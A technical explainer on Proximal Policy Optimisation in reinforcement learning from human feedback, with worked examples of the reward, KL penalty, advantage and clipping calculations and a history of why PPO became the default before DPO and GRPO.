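# Proximal Policy Optimisation in RLHF: why it became the default and how much its implementation matters

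## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the program's parameters so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), also at OpenAI, applied it to a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using human judgements of the model's text as the source of the reward. Their technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT, and for some years PPO was the usual choice for RLHF's final step.

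RLHF addresses the difference between what a language model learns in pretraining and what its users want. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text, so a model with only that training continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produces the right name and then continues with unrelated fragments that look like leftover web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with RLHF and related methods, answers in two sentences and stops. The September 2026 edition of the book describes RLHF as one part of a larger "post-training" process, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes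 from a check such as whether the answer is correct.

The classic papers on PPO for language models date from 2019 to 2022, and their models are obsolete, but the update rule has lasted better. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing a central part of PPO, yet it starts from the same formula that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Much of the difficulty lies outside the formula, in choices made in the code that hardly appear in the published algorithm. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than twenty of these for one pipeline that summarises Reddit posts.

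### The three stages

Two earlier stages produce the model that PPO starts from and the reward it maximises. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known version of this sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The training method is still next-token prediction, but on better text.

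The second stage trains a reward model, a network that gives a whole response one score. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair says which of two responses a person preferred. The reward model is itself a language model: Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned one and replaced its final layer, which normally gives a probability for every token, with a layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

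$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the model instead scores the preferred response 1 lower than the other, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Ziegler and colleagues had asked their labellers to choose the best of four responses and used a four-way version of this loss, which becomes the pairwise one with two options.

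The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. After training the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a constant to the scores so that they averaged zero for the contractors' demonstrations.

The resulting reward is a rough measure of what people want. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers inside it. Part of the error comes from disagreement among people, since the training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Still, an optimiser can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the next stage has to allow for them.

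The third stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the language model so that its responses would score higher.

### The objective and the KL penalty

The language model in this third stage goes by the name of *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to probabilities of actions. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from supervised fine-tuning. Training tries to maximise

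$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)} \,\right].$$

The policy generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ drawn from the collection $D$. The reward model scores the response, and a penalty is subtracted from that score if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does.

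Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of the policy from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly it penalises the policy for moving away from the initial model. At $\beta = 0$ the policy can maximise the score without this penalty, and at a very large $\beta$ it barely changes. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05.

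*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, because a policy that collapses onto a few outputs gives them far more probability than the reference model does and so incurs a large penalty. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Outside that range a high score may mean very little, and training can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while quality falls. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only qualities such as whether a continuation was cheerful in tone.

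Ouyang and colleagues tried a third term, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. They added it because PPO alone had made the model worse on some standard language benchmarks. The models they named InstructGPT were trained with this term, but many later descriptions of RLHF leave it out.

### Text generation as a sequence of actions

A reward model scores a whole response, but a language model produces one token at a time, and PPO works at the level of single tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token so far. The *action* $a_t$ is the next token, one of 50,257 possibilities for GPT-2, and the policy gives each possibility a probability, $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$. The action fully determines the new state, which is the old text with that token added at the end. An *episode* is one complete response, which in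 Stiennon and colleagues' set-up ends when the policy produces the EOS (end-of-sequence) token.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the reward model's score only at the end of the response and set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1; a value below 1 would make later rewards count for less. Ouyang and colleagues described the same arrangement as a "bandit" problem, meaning one decision followed by one reward. That description fits the reward model, which scores a finished response, but the gradient is computed over individual tokens because the network outputs token probabilities.

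The KL term splits neatly between tokens. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t} \left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

A program can therefore penalise each token for its share of the divergence, and these penalties add up to the total penalty in the objective.

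### Policy, sampling policy and reference model

The formulas contain three versions of the language model. All three have the same weights at the start of a run, but their weights differ later.

| | Policy $\pi_\theta$ | Sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its weights change | At every gradient step | Once per batch, when the current policy replaces it | Usually never |
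| What it contributes | The probabilities under training | The responses in the current batch, and their probabilities at the time of writing | The fixed point from which the KL penalty measures distance |

The *sampling policy* is the version of the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. Schulman and colleagues call it the old policy, and "behaviour policy" is another common name. It matters because PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses, and the algorithm has to keep track of how far the two have separated. It does so with the *probability ratio*

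$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

(Schulman and colleagues write $r_t(\theta)$ for this ratio. Some later papers prefer the Greek letter, which avoids confusion with the reward.) A ratio of 1.3 means the token is now 30% more probable than when the model wrote it.

PPO for language models compares the policy being trained with two others. Comparing it with the sampling policy limits how far a single batch can move it, and comparing it with the reference model limits how far it can move over the whole run. Neither limit can replace the other. For example, if a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches, it ends up about six times as high, even though the change in each batch was small.

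Schulman and colleagues also tested a variant of PPO that replaces the clip described below with a KL penalty. That penalty measures the distance between the old policy and the new one, and doesn't involve a reference model. The two penalties are easy to confuse. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during some runs to hold the divergence from the original language model at a target, but Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a careful reconstruction of their code, mistakenly describes this as the divergence between the current and the previous policy.

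### One iteration: sampling, scoring and the penalty

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) divides a PPO iteration into an outer step that collects data with the current policy and an inner loop that optimises on those data. For a language model, the outer step begins with a batch of prompts; Huang and colleagues used 512 per batch. The policy generates a response to each prompt, and the program stores the log-probability of every token in the response. The policy that generated the responses is now called the sampling policy, and the later steps need only these stored log-probabilities from it.

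Next the reward model reads each prompt together with its response and outputs a score. The reference model reads the same text and supplies its own log-probability for every token. The program then has what it needs to compute a reward for each token:

$$r_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\right] \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

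The bracket contains the sampling policy because this calculation happens once per batch, before any gradient step.

The Hugging Face post has a small example that shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "usually" and the response consists of three tokens: a comma, "he" and "would". The reference model gives these tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. A policy that has already trained a little gives −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. The differences are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, so the comma has become about 28% less probable than under the reference model, "he" has barely moved, and "would" is now nearly twice as probable. Suppose that this policy wrote the response, that the reward model scores it 0.4, and that $\beta$ is 0.15, the starting value in the code that the post reconstructs. The three rewards are

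$$-0.15 \times (-0.3315) = 0.0497$$
$$-0.15 \times (-0.0426) = 0.0064$$
$$-0.15 \times 0.6351 + 0.4 = 0.3047.$$

The explanation in the post adds $\beta$ times the difference, but the objective subtracts it. Adding it would give the policy extra reward for moving away from the reference model.

Two of the three tokens have a positive "penalty", meaning their KL estimates are negative. The KL divergence itself can't be negative, but it is an average over everything the policy might write, and a single token is one noisy sample from it. Other estimators of the same average have less noise or different gradients. The three rewards sum to 0.361. The response-level formula gives the same figure, since the differences sum to 0.261 and $0.4 - 0.15 \times 0.261 = 0.361$.

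### Values and advantages

The simplest way to use these rewards would be to raise the probability of every token in a response in proportion to the response's total reward. This is correct on average but very noisy. A total of 0.361 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another where most responses reach 0.8, and even a good response contains tokens that didn't improve it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard remedy, which is to replace the raw total with a measure of how much better or worse the outcome was than expected.

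*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines three quantities for reinforcement learning in general. The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s_t)$, is the expected sum of future rewards if the policy continues from that state. The *action value*, $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, is the same expectation once the next token is fixed. The *advantage* of a token, $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$, measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice in that state. A gradient step weighted by advantages makes a token more probable if it was better than average and less probable if it was worse.

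The true values are unknown, so PPO trains a *value model*, also called the critic, to estimate them. At every token, this network outputs one number that predicts the reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, started it as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score the quality of text.

With a value model $V$ in hand, the simplest estimate of a token's advantage uses only the next step:

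$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The term $\delta_t$ is the change in the value model's prediction of future reward after a token is added, plus any reward given for that token. In text generation, each token leads to exactly one next state, so with $\gamma = 1$ and a perfect value model, $\delta_t$ would equal the advantage exactly. In practice, the value model's errors carry directly into $\delta_t$.

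One can rely less on the value model by waiting longer before consulting it. With $\gamma = 1$, a two-step estimate is $r_t + r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)$, which equals $\delta_t + \delta_{t+1}$, because the intermediate forecast $V(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and drops out. A $k$-step estimate is the sum of $k$ such terms. Longer estimates contain more real reward and less forecast, so they have less bias and more noise. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) takes a weighted average of all of them, giving the $k$-step estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the average simplifies to

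$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$, the forecasts in between cancel, and the estimate becomes the total reward received from this token on, minus $V(s_t)$. Schulman and colleagues show in the 2015 paper that $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias, however bad the value model is, but gives high variance. Huang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which is a common setting, though how well it suits language models is a separate question.

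A program computes the sum backwards from the last token, since $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. To continue the example, suppose the value model's forecasts at the three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 (illustrative numbers, which the post does not give). The value after the end of the response is zero, because no reward is left to collect. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$:

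$$\hat{A}_3 = 0.3047 + 0 - 0.3 = 0.0047$$
$$\hat{A}_2 = (0.0064 + 0.3 - 0.2) + 0.95 \times 0.0047 = 0.1109$$
$$\hat{A}_1 = (0.0497 + 0.2 - 0.1) + 0.95 \times 0.1109 = 0.2551$$

| Token | Log-probability difference from reference | Reward $r_t$ | Value $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.3315 | 0.0497 | 0.1 | 0.1497 | 0.255 |
| he | −0.0426 | 0.0064 | 0.2 | 0.1064 | 0.111 |
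| would | 0.6351 | 0.3047 | 0.3 | 0.0047 | 0.005 |

The last token has by far the largest reward but almost no advantage. The value model had already predicted 0.3 of the final 0.4, and the KL penalty on "would" cancels 0.095 of the remaining 0.1. The comma gets the most credit. It raised the prediction by 0.1, earned another 0.05 because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does, and also receives most of the gains from the tokens after it. A single score at the end of a response thus reaches the earliest tokens through changes in the prediction along the way and through the sum in GAE.

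Most implementations then whiten the advantages, shifting and rescaling them across the batch to zero mean and unit variance. This often makes a small positive advantage like the third one negative.

### The clipped gradient steps

The plain policy gradient, which PPO builds on, maximises the average of $\hat{A}_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ and takes one step per batch. Taking only one step is wasteful because writing and scoring the responses takes so much computation. However, Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large changes in the policy. They tested objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. An objective that used the unrestricted ratio averaged −0.39, while the same objective with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The small control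 networks in these tests differ greatly from language models, but stale data causes the same problem in both.

The *clipped objective* for a batch is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\Big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right],$$

where the hat on $\mathbb{E}_t$ marks an average over the tokens in the batch. The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the *clip range*, from 0.8 to 1.2 when $\epsilon = 0.2$, and otherwise returns the nearer edge. The optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to make the whole expression larger.

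The comma in the example has an advantage of 0.255. If a few gradient steps raise its ratio to 1.3, the unclipped term is $1.3 \times 0.255 = 0.332$ and the clipped term is $1.2 \times 0.255 = 0.306$. The minimum is 0.306, and a small change in the token's probability no longer changes it, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update.

If the advantage is instead −0.255 and the ratio is 1.3, a bad token has become more probable, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other tokens, since all tokens share the same weights. The unclipped term is −0.332 and the clipped term is −0.306, so the minimum is the unclipped term. That term still depends on the token's probability, so its gradient is nonzero and the update lowers that probability.

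| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.255 | 0.332 | 0.306 | 0.306 | None |
| 1.3 | −0.255 | −0.332 | −0.306 | −0.332 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | 0.255 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.179 | Raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −0.255 | −0.179 | −0.204 | −0.204 | None |

The gradient disappears only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the full gradient still applies. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it never exceeds the unclipped one. It ignores an apparent gain from a very large probability ratio but still counts an apparent loss.

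The first gradient step on a batch is a special case. At that moment the policy and the sampling policy have the same weights, so every ratio is exactly 1. That lies inside the clip range for any positive $\epsilon$, the two terms in the minimum are equal, and the clip cannot act on any token. The gradient of the ratio at this point is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

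which means that PPO's first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. The clip starts to matter with the second. Huang and colleagues, like Ziegler and colleagues before them, passed over each batch four times (four *epochs*) without dividing it, so each batch gave four gradient steps, of which the last three could meet the clip. If a program splits the batch into minibatches, only the first minibatch of the first epoch has ratios of exactly 1. And if it takes a single step per batch, the clip does nothing at all.

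All this assumes that an unchanged model gives the same token the same probability each time. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, breaks this assumption, so the ratios differ from 1 before any learning has taken place. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled it.

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the clip as removing the incentive to push the policy away from the old one. This does not strictly limit how far the policy can move, because the probability of a token that contributes no gradient can still change through updates for other tokens or one overly large step. In the Hugging Face post's measurements of OpenAI's original code, the ratios two epochs into training ranged from 0.74 to 1.23, slightly outside the clip range at both ends, although the clip applied less than 0.5% of the time.

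### Training the value model, and starting again

The value model learns during the same steps. Its loss is the squared error between its forecast and a target,

$$L^{\text{VF}} = \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,$$

and the usual target is the forecast from the start of the batch plus the estimated advantage. In the example the targets are 0.355, 0.311 and 0.305, against forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The squared errors are 0.065, 0.012 and practically zero, so the value model will mainly learn to expect more at the first token. Next time a response like this one will surprise it less, and the comma's advantage will shrink. Many implementations also clip the change in the forecast, by analogy with the policy.

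In the general form that Schulman and colleagues give, the program maximises everything together:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\text{VF}} + c_2 S,$$

where $S$ is a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. Huang and colleagues set $c_1$ to 0.1. The bonus $S$ does not appear in their list of settings, and Stiennon and colleagues' account of the KL penalty suggests why a language model can do without it, since the penalty already discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs.

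After the last gradient step on a batch, the program discards the responses. The current policy becomes the new sampling policy, every ratio returns to 1, and the program starts on the next batch of prompts. Huang and colleagues repeated this cycle for a million responses, or about 2,000 batches of 512, with four gradient steps per batch and about 7,800 in total. They kept the reference model and the reward model fixed throughout. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, train a new reward model on those comparisons and run PPO again.

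### Four networks in memory

A full PPO run for RLHF keeps four networks available at once. It trains the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. The trained networks need more memory because they require space for gradients and optimiser statistics as well as weights, whereas the frozen ones only run forward passes. The policy that generated the batch doesn't need to be kept as a fifth network, because its log-probabilities are stored when the batch is generated.

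Zheng and colleagues say PPO is hard to train and scale up partly because these four models must be coordinated. Huang and colleagues put the usual number at three or four. For their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, they moved the reference and reward models out of GPU memory, even on machines with eight H100 processors. Only three models are needed if the policy and the value model share one network with two output layers. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because updates to the value function could otherwise damage the pretrained policy early in training. The networks can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly to save computation and partly because full-size reward models were sometimes unstable in training, which made them a poor starting point for the value model.

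Several later methods need fewer models than PPO. RLOO and GRPO compare several responses to the same prompt, so they don't need a value model. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs and needs neither a value model nor a separate reward model.

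## Why PPO became the standard choice, and where it still is

The papers that extended PPO from simulated robots and video games to ChatGPT give little explanation for using it. Detailed reasons appear only in the earlier work on robots and games, where small networks learned to act from scratch.

### Trust regions and the size of a step

A policy gradient gives the direction in which to change a policy's weights, but not how far to move them. In its 2017 announcement of PPO, OpenAI wrote that progress is "hopelessly slow" with small steps and that performance can collapse with large ones. A collapse is hard to undo in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own training data, which gets worse when the policy does.

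Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, approached this as a problem of guarantees. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected reward and $L_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ an estimate of it based on the states that the old policy visits. The estimate has the same value and slope as $J$ at the old policy and becomes less accurate further away. They proved that

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L_{\text{old}}(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

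where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. The two sides are equal at the old policy. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the true reward by at least as much, and an algorithm that keeps doing this never gets worse, provided it knows the advantages exactly.

The penalty is far too strict to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, so a KL divergence of only 0.001 would incur a penalty of almost 40 units of reward. The practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises $L_{\text{old}}$ while keeping the average KL divergence from the old policy below a small constant, which gives up the strict guarantee. RLHF could not have used the guarantee in this form anyway, because it usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, and $C$ then has no finite value.

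TRPO needs extra computation to enforce its limit on policy changes. It uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the constraint, then searches for the best step with the conjugate gradient method. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) attributes the extra computation to this search, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix of second derivatives by a vector. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues presented TRPO as scalable to policies with tens of thousands of parameters, whereas the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues later trained with PPO had 774 million.

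### The case for PPO in 2017

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues also objected that TRPO doesn't work with networks that contain noise such as dropout or that share layers between the policy and the value model. PPO needs only ordinary gradients, and a programmer can add it to a plain policy-gradient program by changing a few lines. It reuses each batch of data for several updates.

The experiments supported PPO without making it the best algorithm at everything. On the seven robotics tasks where clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74, and clipping at 0.3 scored only 0.70. The alarming −0.39 for the version with neither owes its sign to a single task, a running robot called half-cheetah. PPO then beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of the tasks. (A later study traced much of its lead over TRPO to details of the code.)

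On 49 Atari games, PPO's strongest rival was ACER, which stores old experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. PPO learned faster, with the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER. But ACER more often finished ahead, leading in 28 games over the last 100 episodes, compared with 19 for PPO. OpenAI still preferred PPO because ACER did only marginally better on Atari and needed a replay buffer and corrections for outdated data.

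According to the same announcement, OpenAI's researchers had already made PPO their standard reinforcement learning algorithm because it was easy to use and performed well. OpenAI released PPO2 with the announcement, an implementation for graphics processors that ran about three times as fast on Atari as its existing version.

### From robots to language models

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings and rankings for years before PPO existed. A month before the PPO paper appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. They then trained a reward model on the answers and a policy on the reward model, using TRPO for the robotics tasks and A2C, a plain policy-gradient method with a value model, for Atari.

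In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", Christiano and colleagues wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the domain would work. They preferred policy gradient methods in general because their reward model kept changing as new comparisons arrived, and they wanted methods that tolerate a changing reward. This reason became weaker in later work. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches and kept the reward model fixed while PPO ran.

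Christiano and two of his co-authors, Brown and Amodei, also worked on the 2019 language-model paper with Ziegler and colleagues. Radford, one of PPO's inventors, was also a co-author. In describing their method, the team said they used the PPO2 code with most settings at their defaults, but they gave no reason for choosing PPO.

They did check how well PPO was working, using a case where they could calculate the right answer. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether text sounded like a positive review, so no human judgement was involved. For a known reward and a given strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty, theory gives the best possible policy:

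$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Ziegler and colleagues estimated its average reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The test shows that PPO was approaching the optimum, but not whether another algorithm would have needed fewer samples. It covers only policies fairly close to the reference model, because larger distances would have required too many samples.

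A year later, Stiennon and colleagues described their approach as similar to that of the 2019 paper and again used PPO. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues introduced their use of PPO with only the words "Once again following Stiennon et al. (2020)". Near the end of the InstructGPT paper, they note that many other algorithms could be tried, including expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate its own best outputs.

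None of the three OpenAI papers compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. Their baselines are models that were trained by imitation or not fine-tuned at all. People preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. These are strong results for training on human feedback, but they don't show how much PPO contributed.

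Other companies followed. Anthropic used PPO to train the assistant that Bai and colleagues described in 2022. According to Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023), the team trained the first four versions of the chat model with rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and fine-tuning on the one with the highest score. The team then added PPO on top of rejection sampling. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) say in *Back to Basics* that the early RLHF papers, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, cemented PPO's popularity.

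The reasons for PPO therefore have very different standing:

| Reason | Who stated it | Bearing on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler than TRPO | Schulman and colleagues (2017) | Inferred; second-order calculations are a heavier burden on larger networks |
| Several updates per batch | Schulman and colleagues (2017) | Inferred; writing text is slow, and the 2019 team made four passes over each batch |
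| Limited change per update | Schulman and colleagues (2015), then the PPO paper | Inferred, and disputed since 2024 |
| Good results in games and control | Schulman and colleagues (2017) | Indirect, from small networks trained from scratch |
| Already the laboratory's default | OpenAI (2017) | Inferred from the shared authors and the PPO2 code |
| Earlier RLHF work had used it | Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Stated directly |

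Habit and convenience probably explain more of PPO's adoption than the reasons in the first four rows. OpenAI had a fast, tested implementation and people who knew it well, so there was little reason to look further once it worked. Some of the 2017 arguments for PPO also no longer applied by then. The 2019 team switched dropout off, and Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own network, so TRPO's trouble with dropout and shared layers no longer mattered.

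### Do the original reasons apply to language models?

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the problems PPO was designed to solve mostly don't arise in RLHF. PPO's designers were dealing with policies that start out random. The rewards of such a policy vary widely, so its gradients are noisy and one bad update can ruin it. In RLHF the policy starts as a capable language model. It may have tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step, but it puts nearly all the probability on a few of them. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, too noisy for text, but Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those experiments began from random or weak models.

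They tested the argument by weakening PPO's protections one at a time, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data. One protection is setting $\lambda$ below 1 in GAE, which reduces noise but adds some bias. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, although lowering it should have helped if noise were the main danger.

Clipping, the other protection, affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average across the models and data sets tested, because the policy changed so slowly from one batch to the next. Switching it off for both the policy and the value model made no meaningful difference to the reward.

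Finally, Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO treats each token as a separate action. They think it simpler to treat the whole response as one action, since the reward model scores only finished responses. This removes the need for a value model, and they report that REINFORCE and its multi-sample form, RLOO, then outperform PPO.

The clipping result comes from running PPO without the clip, which is more convincing than the 5% figure alone because a clip that rarely acts could still prevent a serious failure. But these curves show the reward model's score during training, which can rise while quality falls. The clip is also redundant only under some training settings. With a higher learning rate or more passes over each batch, the ratios would move further from 1 and the clip would act more often.

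The case also depends on the task. Ahmadian and colleagues worked with dialogue answers and Reddit summaries. The summaries were short because Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts whose human-written summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. Later models are often trained to reason through hard mathematical problems or complete programming tasks with tools, which brings back several of the old difficulties.

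A response can run to many thousands of tokens, and if every token receives credit for the final outcome, most of that credit goes to tokens that had no influence on it, which makes the gradient noisier. A good value model could identify the steps that mattered. When the model uses tools, their output enters the text partway through, so the next state no longer depends only on the model's choice, and it is harder to treat the episode as one action. Long responses also finish at very different times, so a laboratory may keep its processors busy by training on text that an older version of the policy wrote. This pushes the probability ratios away from 1 before the first update.

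The argument from a strong start also weakens on hard problems. A pretrained model is a strong starting point for summarising a Reddit post because most of its attempts are reasonable. On a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, it is much like the randomly initialised policies of 2017, because rewards are rare and gradients depend on a few lucky samples.

In *VAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance kept PPO's value model for long mathematical reasoning, arguing that it can assign credit more precisely than a comparison of whole responses. Most other developers have settled on a compromise. GRPO, the method that spread most widely in 2025, drops the value model, as Ahmadian and colleagues recommended, but keeps PPO's clipping, which they had found unnecessary.

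### PPO in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models had largely moved away from PPO before GRPO became popular. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented DPO as a stable, lightweight alternative to a "complex and often unstable" procedure. DPO was attractive because PPO can require four models in memory and, according to Ahmadian and colleagues, takes niche expertise to tune well. In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert dated the last major breakthrough in open models to the DPO-trained releases of the previous autumn. He described his group's new PPO models as the first decent ones in quite a while that were anywhere near the state of the art.

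Companies seemed to disagree. Lambert reported hearing in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". This is hearsay, and he noted that nobody had said which evaluations the figure referred to. His group built its own PPO implementation partly to check the claim and found a smaller advantage.

Developers of open models returned to reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable rewards, and by then PPO had competition. The Allen Institute for AI's *Tülu 3* (2024) used DPO for preferences and PPO for problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 (2025) describes using GRPO for both preference and verifiable rewards. Alibaba's *Qwen3* (2025) reports using GRPO for its reasoning stage, and the Allen Institute had switched from PPO to a modified GRPO by *Olmo 3* (2025).

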